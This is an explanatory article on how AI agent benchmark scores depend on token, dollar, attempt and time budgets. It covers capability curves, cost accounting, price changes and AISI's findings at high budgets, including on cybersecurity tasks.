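# Reporting AI agent evaluations by cost, attempts and time

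## What a single agent score leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser and seeing what each tool returns. Developers, customers and governments test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for marking each one. They usually publish one number, the percentage of tasks the agent solved. That percentage depends on the model, but also on how long the testers let the agent work, how many tries they allowed, what software they put around the model and how hard they worked on that software beforehand. Someone who sees only the percentage can't tell how much each of these contributed.

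### From a prompt to a score

In one small programming job, an agent has to fix a bug that lets people log in to a website with the password field empty. The example is adapted from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from the AI company Anthropic.

The model can only read and write text. The scaffold, which Anthropic also calls an agent harness, does everything else. It is the software around the model: its instructions, tools and memory, and the rules for retrying and stopping. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt with the bug report and a list of tools. The model writes a request to open the login code, and the scaffold opens the file, adds its contents to the text so far and sends it all back. The model then writes an edit, the scaffold applies it, and the model requests a run of the website's tests. One test fails, so the model edits again. This continues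 until the model writes that the job is finished or the agent hits a limit. One complete run, from the prompt to the last step, is a trajectory.

A script then checks that the site now rejects an empty password and a missing one, and that whatever worked before still works. The trajectory scores 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from bug reports on public Python projects, uses much the same rule. The published percentage is the average of the ones and zeros over all the tasks. As Anthropic points out, a test of "an agent" is a test of the model and the scaffold working together, so the percentage applies to that combination.

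The limit that ends a trajectory is often set in tokens, the chunks of text (a short word or part of a longer one) that a model reads and writes. Tokens add up quickly because the scaffold sends the whole record back to the model at every step, and each step makes the record longer. If the first prompt is 5,000 tokens long and each step adds 2,000, the record is 65,000 tokens long after 30 steps, but the model has read about a million tokens in total.

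A budget is the limit on what a trajectory, or a set of trajectories, may use. Testers can set it in tokens, dollars, attempts, turns or time, and often set more than one limit. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap reusable software, gives each run 10 hours and 5 million tokens. The token count depends on how the study chose to weight tokens. An output token counts twice as much as a fresh input token, and an input token cached from an earlier step counts a tenth as much.

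Now suppose the budget for the password bug is 200,000 tokens. The agent finds the faulty line at token 195,000, runs out before it can finish the edit, and scores 0. Another agent spends its whole budget searching the wrong folder and also scores 0. The script checks only the final state of the code, so the two failures look identical in the results, even though with a slightly larger budget probably only the first agent would have fixed the bug.

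### One model, three scores

The figures below are invented for a benchmark of 20 such bugs, run with one model and one scaffold. Only the token limit and the number of attempts change, and a task counts as solved if any attempt at it passes.

| Token limit per attempt | Attempts per task | Most tokens allowed per task | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 6 of 20 | 30% |
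| 1 million | 1 | 1 million | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| 1 million | 3 | 3 million | 12 of 20 | 60% |

The score rises from 30% to 45% because the larger limit lets the agent finish three tasks it was still making progress on when the smaller limit stopped it. It rises to 60% because the agent solves three more tasks on a later attempt after failing the first. All three scores are correct, so if a rival company reports 50% on the same benchmark without giving the limit or the number of attempts, nobody can tell which model is better.

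The 60% figure also applies only if someone can tell which of the three attempts worked. A benchmark's marking script does this, but a firm fixing its own bugs may have no such script, so 45% is probably a better estimate for that firm.

An agent's score can depend heavily on its token limit. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) tested agents on building circuit simulations. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, one configuration passed 1 of 48 runs (about 2%), because the agent used up its tokens before writing anything. With the limit doubled to 230,000 and no change of model, it passed 32 of 62 (about 52%). In a control batch of four runs, the task text still stated the old limit while the software enforced the new one, and all four passed. The sample is small, but it suggests that the extra tokens made the difference and that the limit stated in the task text mattered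 little. The rerun at the higher limit was needed to find out how much of the failure was due to the old one, since the agent might also have been handling the simulation tools badly.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes an agent's score as a function, s(x), where x is expenditure in money, tokens or time. Evaluators usually pick one value of x and publish the score there. That is good enough if the curve flattens at a fairly low x, because any reasonable budget then gives nearly the same score. If the score keeps climbing at high expenditure, the published result depends mostly on the value of x at which the testers stopped.

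A capability curve plots an agent's performance against its budget. A score taken where the curve is still rising is budget-censored, meaning that it is only a lower bound on what the agent can do and the upper limit is unknown. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes the same point in its plain-language account, *More compute, more capability*.

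### Three proposals, and who needs them

This has led to three proposals, which people tend to conflate. It helps to treat them separately because a report can satisfy one and fail the others.

One option is to report results over a range of budgets. This matters most to buyers. A company that wants an agent to maintain its code has a price in mind, and wants to know what it would get for that price and for double. In the invented case, a score of 60% may cost up to three times as much per task as a score of 45%, and whether the extra solved tasks are worth it depends on what an unfixed bug costs the company. Researchers also need the range to tell whether a new model is better or merely used more tokens. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model for cybersecurity work, argues that an agent's score is meaningful only relative to a disclosed budget, and that the best of several long attempts cannot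 be plotted on the same axis as a single attempt at a fixed budget.

Testers can also disclose how they obtained the result. Two laboratories can both report "1 million tokens, three attempts" even if one let the agent see whether its first answer was wrong before it tried again and the other started afresh each time. Hariri et al. (2026) list the methods now called "test-time scaling": extending one line of reasoning, sampling many finished answers and then voting on or checking them, and searching over partial answers. These methods differ in how their computation is counted and how they fail, so an accuracy figure reported without its procedure is hard to compare with others. Changing the scaffold can also drastically alter both cost and accuracy, as the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found. Disclosure mainly helps researchers, who have to reproduce results or build on them, but buyers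 also need it if they plan to run a different scaffold from the one tested.

The last proposal is to state a ceiling, and it applies only where the capability is dangerous. Suppose the tasks are break-ins to computer networks, and safety evaluators at a company or a government institute have to judge whether the model is safe to release. A buyer misled by a low score passes over a useful product, but these evaluators may clear a model that somebody with more money and patience can turn into a weapon. They need to consider the determined deployer, a person or group with a stated budget, skill and amount of time who tries to get the most out of the model. Noam Brown, a researcher who gave the talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposed that preparedness frameworks, the documents in which AI companies tie safeguards to measured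 capabilities, should take account of realistic high-compute use.

An upper bound on what an agent can do is the hardest of the three to establish. Every run is evidence of something the agent can do, so testing raises the lower bound. An upper bound also has to cover runs that nobody has tried, with untested budgets and perhaps scaffolds that don't exist yet, so it needs an argument as well as data.

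### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to report results by budget goes back to *Show Your Work* (Dodge and colleagues, 2019), which predates today's agents and addressed tuning. Before training a model, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the model makes at each step. They usually try many combinations, keep the one that does best on validation data (examples set aside for making such choices) and publish its test score. A team that can run 1,000 trials will tend to find a better combination than a team that can run ten, even if its method is no better.

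They proposed publishing the expected best validation score for each number of trials. In one experiment, they compared logistic regression, a simple method, with a neural network at sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment, running 50 random settings of each. The best network reached 40.5% accuracy and the best logistic regression 39.8%, so an ordinary results table would rank the network first. But the curves of expected score show that logistic regression is the better choice with fewer than ten trials. In another experiment, they estimated that matching the published score of a well-known question-answering model takes 55 trials, or 18 days of computing on a graphics processor. The original paper had not reported its tuning budget.

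The curve uses existing scores, so it requires no extra runs. In another invented example, three trials score 36%, 38% and 40%. The expected score from one trial is the mean, 38%. The expected best score from two trials is the average of the better scores in every possible pair. Those scores are 38%, 40% and 40%, which average about 39.3%.

Dodge and colleagues' own formula gives a slightly lower figure, 38.9%, because it also counts pairs that contain the same trial twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this formula underestimates on average, and supplied the version that uses only distinct trials. In the paper's simulations with 25 trials, the error was large enough to put the weaker of two networks ahead at the right-hand end of the curve, which shows results for large budgets.

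If each agent trial is scored 1 for success or 0 for failure instead of by accuracy, the expected best of k trials is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which agent researchers call pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an agent that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in three attempts about 66% of the time. Applying Tang and colleagues' corrected formula to these ones and zeros gives the standard estimator of pass@k.

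The timing of the spending has changed. A team tunes a model before releasing it, and each use after that used to cost roughly the same small amount. An agent uses inference compute, which is computation spent while the model works on a task, and whoever runs the agent decides how much. The budget is therefore now partly the user's choice, and the 2019 problem arises on every run. It also remains during development, because people still tune prompts and scaffolds before the test. The problem is harder with agents because a researcher choosing among 50 trained models can see all 50 validation scores, while a user looking at three attempted bug fixes often has no such scores.

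Dodge and colleagues also made an early case for disclosure. They drew up a checklist of what an experimental paper should report and checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a language processing conference, against it. No paper reported every item, and only 10% gave the number of tuning trials. Dodge and colleagues made no claim about what would happen beyond the number of trials actually run, but putting an upper bound on a dangerous capability requires going beyond that number.

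Two later works applied the idea to agents. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton, 2024) proposed that evaluations control for cost and report it alongside accuracy. It also separated the needs of researchers studying models from those of developers choosing one for a product. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) proposed that evaluators report capability as a function of inference compute, specify the rules of the test and compare generations of models at matched budgets. It called for reporting both ends of the curve, because the high-compute end is informative about well-resourced actors and the low-compute end about misuse by people with very little to spend.

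## Choosing what to measure and the unit of the budget

Two agents with the same token budget can have very different dollar budgets, and two with the same deadline can use very different amounts of computation. Testers have to choose which quantity to match based on the claim they want to make. They should write that claim down before the first run, because a test that supports one claim often can't support another.

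### What each claim needs

Suppose two suppliers, A and B, each sell an agent that fixes bugs. The simplest claim to test is "this firm should buy A". Testers should leave each agent as its supplier sells it, with its own model, prompts and scaffold, since that is what the firm would get. They should give both agents the same bugs, similar to the firm's own, the same help from staff, and the same spending limit or deadline, because the firm decides these. If A wins, the firm should buy it even if the win comes from a clever scaffold around a mediocre model.

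Differences between scaffolds can make it hard to tell whether A's model is stronger than B's. Testers usually run both models in one scaffold with the same tools and limits. This isolates the model, but a scaffold that engineers spent months fitting to A's model may handicap B's. Testers can instead build a scaffold for each model with equal effort, such as two weeks of an engineer's time each. Both designs are defensible, but they can rank the models differently, so testers have to state which one they used.

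Evaluations whose costs are compared also have to word their tasks the same way. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five bugs from SWE-bench Verified, varying the description of the bug and the model's thinking effort. Replacing a full specification with a short statement of what the user needed made runs cost 29.7% more on average, and 115% more on one task, without measurably changing the success rate. If two laboratories describe the same bugs differently, a cost difference of a quarter may come from the descriptions alone.

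To show that a scaffold helps, testers keep the model fixed and compare the scaffold with a simpler method at equal total spending. A single try by the bare model is too weak a baseline, because an elaborate scaffold often makes several tries internally and, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, retrying alone can raise accuracy. A fairer baseline is the bare model with as many retries as the scaffold's budget would buy.

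Testers can measure how fast the field is moving by tracking either the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score or the best score achievable within a fixed budget. Claims about this pace let testers change more between measurements than other claims do. The benchmark and its scoring have to stay the same, but the model, scaffold and supplier can all change, because those changes are the progress being measured.

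When evaluations don't fix the budget, some of the apparent progress comes from extra spending. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimated yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed cut the rate by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68 on a log-odds scale. But controlling for price made no difference among the seven models that set outright records, and the effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified.

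The last claim is "this is the most the model could do". To support it, testers should tailor everything to the model, including the prompts, the scaffold and any extra training, and fix only the resources, at the level available to the determined deployer they have in mind. Fairness between models doesn't matter for this claim, because a restriction that holds back two models equally still makes both look less capable than they are.

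### Models and products

The first two claims belong to product developers and researchers, two groups that Kapoor and colleagues distinguished in *AI Agents That Matter*. Product developers do downstream evaluation to choose what to build on. Researchers do model evaluation to learn which changes to a model's design or training data make it more accurate.

Researchers and product developers need different measures of cost. Researchers have good reason to avoid dollars, since prices change after the test and a large company may charge less just because it is large. They usually count something technical, such as the computation used in training or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Product developers need the dollar cost, and an updated figure when it changes.

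Technical substitutes for cost can mislead such a developer. When the French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x22B model, it published a chart that used active parameters, the parameters a model uses for each token, as a substitute for cost. On that chart, the earlier Mixtral 8x7B seemed to cost about as much as Meta's Llama 2 13B. In June 2024, it cost twice as much on Anyscale, a company that sells access to models. Kapoor and colleagues presume that Mistral chose the measure because it flattered its own models, and they warn that other model developers could do the same.

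Kapoor and colleagues' main example is NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels that run from 50,000 to over a million words. It gives the model a novel once and asks all the questions about it together, which is a reasonable way to test whether a model can handle long texts. But people who use a question-answering bot ask one question at a time, and the model has to process the novel again for each. An alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the novel for relevant passages and gives the model only those. Kapoor and colleagues found the two designs about equally accurate. RAG cost half as much as giving the model the whole novel when the questions were asked together, but less than a twentieth as much when they were asked separately. A developer who relied on the benchmark would therefore overestimate RAG's relative cost about tenfold.

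Those figures date from 2024, and caching has probably narrowed the gap. A provider can store its processing of a text and charge less for using it again. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes OpenAI's terms for its GPT-5.6 models on his weblog. Storing a text costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and each later reading costs a tenth of the ordinary price. If a reader asks 20 questions in a row about a novel of 100,000 tokens, caching cuts the cost of reading the novel from that of 2 million tokens at the ordinary price to that of 315,000. But OpenAI guarantees to keep the text for only 30 minutes, so someone who asks one question every evening may save nothing. A test meant for the bot's developer would have to copy the timing of the questions as well as their content.

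Gundlach and colleagues argue that money matters to the scientific question too, because a better score is a smaller practical advance if it took far more computation. They want evaluators to publish prices routinely. Reporting both token counts and dollar costs would satisfy both groups. Kapoor and colleagues recommend this for downstream evaluation, and they built a prototype web page where users can enter current prices and see the costs change.

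### Six ways to count a budget

| Unit | What it captures | What it hides | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Size of the model; mix of new, cached and output tokens | Counts for a finished run stay correct, but newer models may need more or fewer |
| Dollars | What a buyer pays | Discounts and the provider's profit or loss | Badly, whenever a price changes |
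| Attempts | Number of chances to succeed | Length of each attempt | The count stays correct, but one attempt may come to include far more work |
| Turns | Exchanges between model and scaffold | How much happens in each exchange | Newer agents may do more per turn |
| Wall-clock time | How long the user waits | Agents working in parallel; queues and slow servers | Changes with the provider's hardware and load |
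| Hardware time | How long the run occupies computer chips | Type of chip; how many users share it | Newer chips do more per hour |

Tokens are the easiest of these to record, but a token isn't a standard unit. Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and a large model does more computation per token than a small one, so the price of a token varies by model. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about data, priced models in October 2026 at between $0.06 and $10 per million input tokens. With the study's plain agent, a task cost about 150 times as much on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ($8.46) as on GLM, an open-weight model ($0.055).

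Tokens within one run also differ in price. In Smékal's experiment, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, partly because 96.3% of the input came from the cache. A limit on total tokens would therefore mostly have restricted cached input, which is cheap. For such a run, separate limits on output and uncached input would track cost more closely.

In the same experiment, the number of turns tracked cost much more closely, with a correlation of 0.953 on logarithmic scales across 2,390 successful runs. But every run used the same model and the same simple scaffold, and the correlation would not hold for an agent that opens ten files in one turn. Attempts are an even rougher measure. When Smékal repeated an identical task, the cost typically varied by a factor of about 1.34, and earlier research he cites found that identical runs differed by up to 30 times in the number of tokens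 used. A budget of "three attempts" therefore needs to include the average cost of an attempt and some indication of the spread.

Time limits suit buyers with a deadline, but they favor systems that run many agents at once. Ten agents running in parallel for an hour can use as much computation as one agent running for ten hours. Faster models can also do more work within the same time limit. OpenAI claims that its small model GPT-5.6 Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier and does the same task nearly nine times faster, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*. If the claim holds, a model can now do several times as much work at that level in an hour.

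Hardware time is the closest of the six to computation, and it works well for models that testers run on their own machines. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't publish it. It is also hard to convert between chips, because how fast an agent runs depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. *Our latest work*, a listing from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Converting old chip-hours into new ones by arithmetic speed alone would probably underestimate what the new chips can do.

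### Costs that go missing

Whatever the unit, some of the spending tends to go uncounted. Cached input is a common example. *Same Context, Different Agents* had cache records for three OpenAI models but none for Claude, Gemini or GLM. Its costs for the models without records are therefore upper limits, which may make those models look more expensive than they are. The study repriced the runs twice, first assuming no caching and then assuming that every repeated passage was cached, and only one of its comparisons changed direction. Other testers with incomplete cache records could do the same.

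A scaffold may also hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which are further copies of the model, and a log of the lead agent alone omits their tokens. In the same study, splitting the work among several agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models. The agent's budget should also include the cost of any judges or verifiers (models that check an answer before the agent submits it) that a user would need, but not the cost of the benchmark's own marking script, which a user would never run.

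Some charges, such as those for web searches, aren't billed by the token. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), which includes a table of the AI work behind the paper, leaves these fees out and says so. It marks rows that have no usable price "unpriced" so that nobody reads the gap as zero.

Failed runs are easy to leave out of cost figures because the software often reports an error instead of a result. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents for professional work, calculates cost only from runs that finished without a technical failure, and it drops any task that has no finished run. That works for comparing token use, which is the paper's purpose, but a buyer pays for the crashes too. If ten runs cost $1 each and three crash, the average finished run still costs $1, but the buyer has paid $10 for seven results, or about $1.43 each.

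Human help can change the result more than any of these. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple feedback from people raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. Reports should list the helpers' hours and skill level alongside the token count.

Help also makes it less clear what counts as one task. Arena, a website that ranks models by how they perform for its users, treats a whole exchange, such as four rounds of discussion about arranging sheet music for the violin, as a single task. It reports the model's cost per task, which doesn't include the value of the user's time. Later tasks in a session cost more because the record is longer, and people hold longer sessions with models they like. Arena counts at most the first three tasks in a session so that popular models don't look expensive merely because people keep using them.

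### Why a dollar figure needs a date

Gundlach and colleagues estimated from archived prices that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025. For SWE-bench Verified, the only one of their three benchmarks that tests agents, they estimated a factor of 4.7. That estimate rests on only 13 data points and has a 90% interval of 0.7 to 32, so they can't rule out that the cost rose. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Each token became cheaper, but the new record-holders were often bigger and used many more tokens.

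Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports a steeper estimate from Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, who found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell about 13-fold per year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at about 66% per quarter, and the rate slowed to 32% after two years. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the same report, adds Epoch's caveat that real users save less because they don't constantly switch to the cheapest model.

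*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline by using a different measure. It compared the posted price per token of equally capable models across the whole market from January 2025 to July 2026. That price fell by about 40% per year, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Each model's own price fell by only about 7% per year. Almost all the improvement came from new models that did more for a similar price.

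An agent's cost depends on how many tokens it uses per task as well as the price of each token. The first version of Zhu's paper reported a result for the price per completed task, but he later withdrew it. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had applied it to all the earlier months. With that data he couldn't tell whether the price per task had risen or fallen, and he recommends measuring token counts every month. Gundlach and colleagues had a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified, where cached tokens make up much of the cost. They found no historical cache prices and had to use current ones.

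These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch follow a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, whereas Zhu's figure describes the market as a whole. But none of them shows what a particular run from last year would cost today. The same model may cost as much as it did then or a fifth as much, and a different model may do the job for less than either. Readers can calculate the current cost directly from the original token counts and a current price list.

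A reported price has to include the seller's name as well as the date, because the date alone may not identify the price. Zhu found one model that had three prices at its release: a launch discount from its developer, a standard price in an aggregator's records, and the prices of resellers.

### One run priced on two days

In the 30-step run from the previous section, the prompt starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each step. If the model writes 500 of those 2,000 tokens and a tool returns the rest, the model writes 15,000 tokens over the whole run and reads 1,020,000. It reads 63,000 of those for the first time, and the other 957,000 come from the cache.

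The run uses GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens when OpenAI announced it. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut these prices by roughly 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, three weeks after the launch. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, the new prices began on 30 July. In the table, we assume that the rules for cached input stayed the same.

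| Kind of token | Tokens | Price per million, 29 July | Cost | Price per million, 30 July | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input, stored in the cache | 63,000 | $1.25 | 7.88¢ | $0.25 | 1.58¢ |
| Input read from the cache | 957,000 | $0.10 | 9.57¢ | $0.02 | 1.91¢ |
| Output | 15,000 | $6.00 | 9.00¢ | $1.20 | 1.80¢ |
| Total | 1,035,000 | | 26.45¢ | | 5.29¢ |

Dollars are a poor measure of computation, even for one model over one month. The agent did the same work for a fifth of the price, but as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the computation behind it fell by much less. Willison (2026) quotes the company as crediting its software improvements with a 20% cut in serving costs, and Axios also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

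The split between kinds of token affects the cost nearly as much as the date does. Without the cache, the run would have cost $1.11 on 29 July, about four times what it cost with the cache. If the testers had published only the total of 1,035,000 tokens, a reader could have estimated the cost at anywhere from about 10 cents, if every token came from the cache, to over $6, if every token was output.

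The price cut also changed comparisons between models. OpenAI left the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, at $5 and $30 per million tokens. A run with the same token counts on Sol cost $1.32 on both days, five times as much as on Luna on 29 July and 25 times as much a day later. A buyer who had found Sol worth the extra cost might reasonably have changed their mind after the cut, without any new test results.

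Even the ranking of two agents by cost can flip if the prices of input and output tokens change by different amounts. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves this in general for pairs of tasks, and the same can happen with agents. Suppose one agent reads 540,000 tokens and writes 20,000, while another reads 100,000 and writes 100,000, with no caching. At $1 per million tokens for input and $6 for output, the first agent costs 66 cents and the second costs 70. If the output price drops to $5, the first costs 64 cents and the second costs 60.

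Another problem with a dollar limit is that how much the agent can do depends on the price. With a 10-cent cap, this run would have stopped partway at the 29 July price and finished under the cap at the 30 July price. Testers who want to repeat an evaluation later should record the token limit equivalent to the dollar cap at the time.

Lower prices let the same deployer do more with a dangerous capability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly, so an expensive capability may not stay expensive. $1,000 would have paid for about 3,800 runs like this one on 29 July and about 18,900 on 30 July, so a safety assessment that assumed the first number would have been out of date a day later.

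## Measuring performance across token budgets

Testers can plot a capability curve from one set of runs. They run each task to one high cap and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. An agent that solves a task after 3 million tokens would also have solved it under a limit of 5 million, but would have run out under a limit of 2 million, so testers can calculate the score at every budget below the cap.

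### One set of runs, every budget

McFadyen and colleagues express this in two formulas. Let s_i be the final score of run i, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let κ_i be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. At a budget of t tokens, the run contributes

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve is the average over all N runs:

y(t) = (S_1(t) + S_2(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

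Suppose an agent makes ten runs, each capped at 10 million tokens. Six succeed, after 0.4M, 0.9M, 2M, 3M, 6M and 8M tokens, and four fail. Two runs had succeeded by 1M tokens, so the score at that budget is 20%. The score is 40% at 5M and 60% at 10M. For scale, the 30-step run priced in the previous section used about 1M tokens.

A reader also needs to know whether the score had stopped rising at the cap. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score there with the score at half the cap:

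g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

The denominator is about 0.301. Dividing by it converts the gain from the last doubling of the budget into a rate per tenfold increase, in percentage points. In the example, the last doubling added 20 points, so g is about 66. This is only a local rate, since another 66 points would take the score past 100%. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat when g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. The example's g is far above 1, so its 60% is a budget-censored score.

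With only ten runs, both numbers are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 60% score is about 31% to 83%, using Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. The slope depends on the two runs that first succeeded between 5M and 10M. The interval for two out of ten is about 6% to 51%, which gives a slope of about 19 to 169 points. The points on the curve all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent, and an unlucky set of runs lowers the whole curve.

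It is harder to show that a curve is flat than that it is rising. One late success proves that the agent can succeed late. But if a quarter of runs would succeed between 5M and 10M tokens, ten runs would still include no such success about 6% of the time, and the curve would look flat in that range.

The one-point threshold is also finer than many evaluations can measure. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes among the 500 runs give a slope of 1.3, which is enough for the curve to count as rising. With 12 tasks, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5. Testers should publish the number of late successes next to the slope so that readers can see when the classification depends on one or two runs.

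For tasks with partial credit, the formula above makes the curve too low at small budgets, because it gives a run no credit until it reaches its best score, even if it earned most of that score much earlier. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) instead credits each run at every budget with the best score it has reached by that point, which is probably the better choice.

### What AISI found above the usual budgets

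McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive generations of models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All used the same plain scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. They ran each model ten times on every task in five benchmarks, five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without. A run counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct, which is more generous than most real uses (discussed in the next section).

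The analysis also includes results that AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests, again with five runs per task. The first is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent has to find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ten models attempted these tasks with a cap of 50M tokens. The second is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which five models attempted with up to 100M tokens. The seven benchmarks cover 12 models in all.

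For the first five benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their own cap with the score at the budget other evaluators typically allow. Where the published limit was in hours or turns, they measured how many tokens their agents had used when they reached it. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and puts the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical published budget | AISI's cap | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
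|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line jobs) | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two large gains varied between models by about 11 points either way on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. FrontierMath also has only 12 tasks here, so one unusual problem can noticeably shift its average.

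TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because AISI's cap was only about 1.4 times the typical budget. The score was rising nearly as fast per tenfold increase in budget as on FrontierMath. The 7.3M starting point is also generous, because it corresponds to the longest time limit on any TerminalBench task, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes.

The starting point also explains why the table seems to contradict AISI's plain-language account, which reports that raising the budget from 1M to 10M tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. That gain starts from near the bottom of the range of published budgets, which begins at about 0.9M for TerminalBench and 0.5M for SWE-Bench Pro. The table starts at the top of that range, where the agents had already solved most of the tasks they would solve.

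The 25% is probably also a relative gain. The same account reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam with budgets up to 5M tokens. If that meant 22 percentage points, it would be nearly twice the whole gain in the table, even though the table starts from a much smaller budget. Average scores on the two software benchmarks ended at about two-thirds, so a 25% relative gain would be a rise from roughly 53% to 66%. This larger gain is the relevant one for someone whose agent stops at 1M tokens, while someone who already allows 16M can expect very little from allowing more.

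By the one-point test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, the scores of all six models had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores leveled off early while the newer models mostly kept improving, so a cap high enough for the two oldest models was too low for most of the newer ones.

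A curve can flatten for different reasons. On The Last Ones, the curves for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both flattened within the tested range. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5's flattened because the model was too weak to use the extra tokens, and Mythos Preview's because it had already completed most of the steps.

AISI argues that results differ between benchmarks because extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. HealthBench gives the agent no tools and no such check. This explanation fits the results, but McFadyen and colleagues tested only one scaffold and can't rule out that HealthBench scores would also have risen with more tokens under a different scaffold or a better automatic marker.

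### Reach, reliability and efficiency

An average score of 50% may mean that an agent solves half the tasks every time or all the tasks half the time. The second kind of agent is more useful to anyone who can retry, and more worrying if the tasks are break-ins. McFadyen and colleagues therefore divide performance into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

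They fitted each part against the models' release dates on six benchmarks, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Reach improved on all six. Between the oldest and newest models, the fitted chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks, and less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

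Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the fit implies that the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens per solved task as the oldest. This comparison could mislead, since newer models also solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues repeated it on the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model could solve, and the newest model used about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

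Most of the progress at high budgets therefore came from solving more tasks and solving them more consistently. However, average scores can hide regressions. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A report that plots reach and reliability against the token budget, alongside the average score, shows which of them improved with extra tokens.

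### Cyber tasks at tens of millions of tokens

The case for large budgets is strongest in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* covers a joint study with Irregular, which tests the security of AI models. AISI allowed each run 50M tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. Raising AISI's budget from 10M to 50M tokens let them solve another 8% or so of its tasks, which would have looked impossible under a 10M cap.

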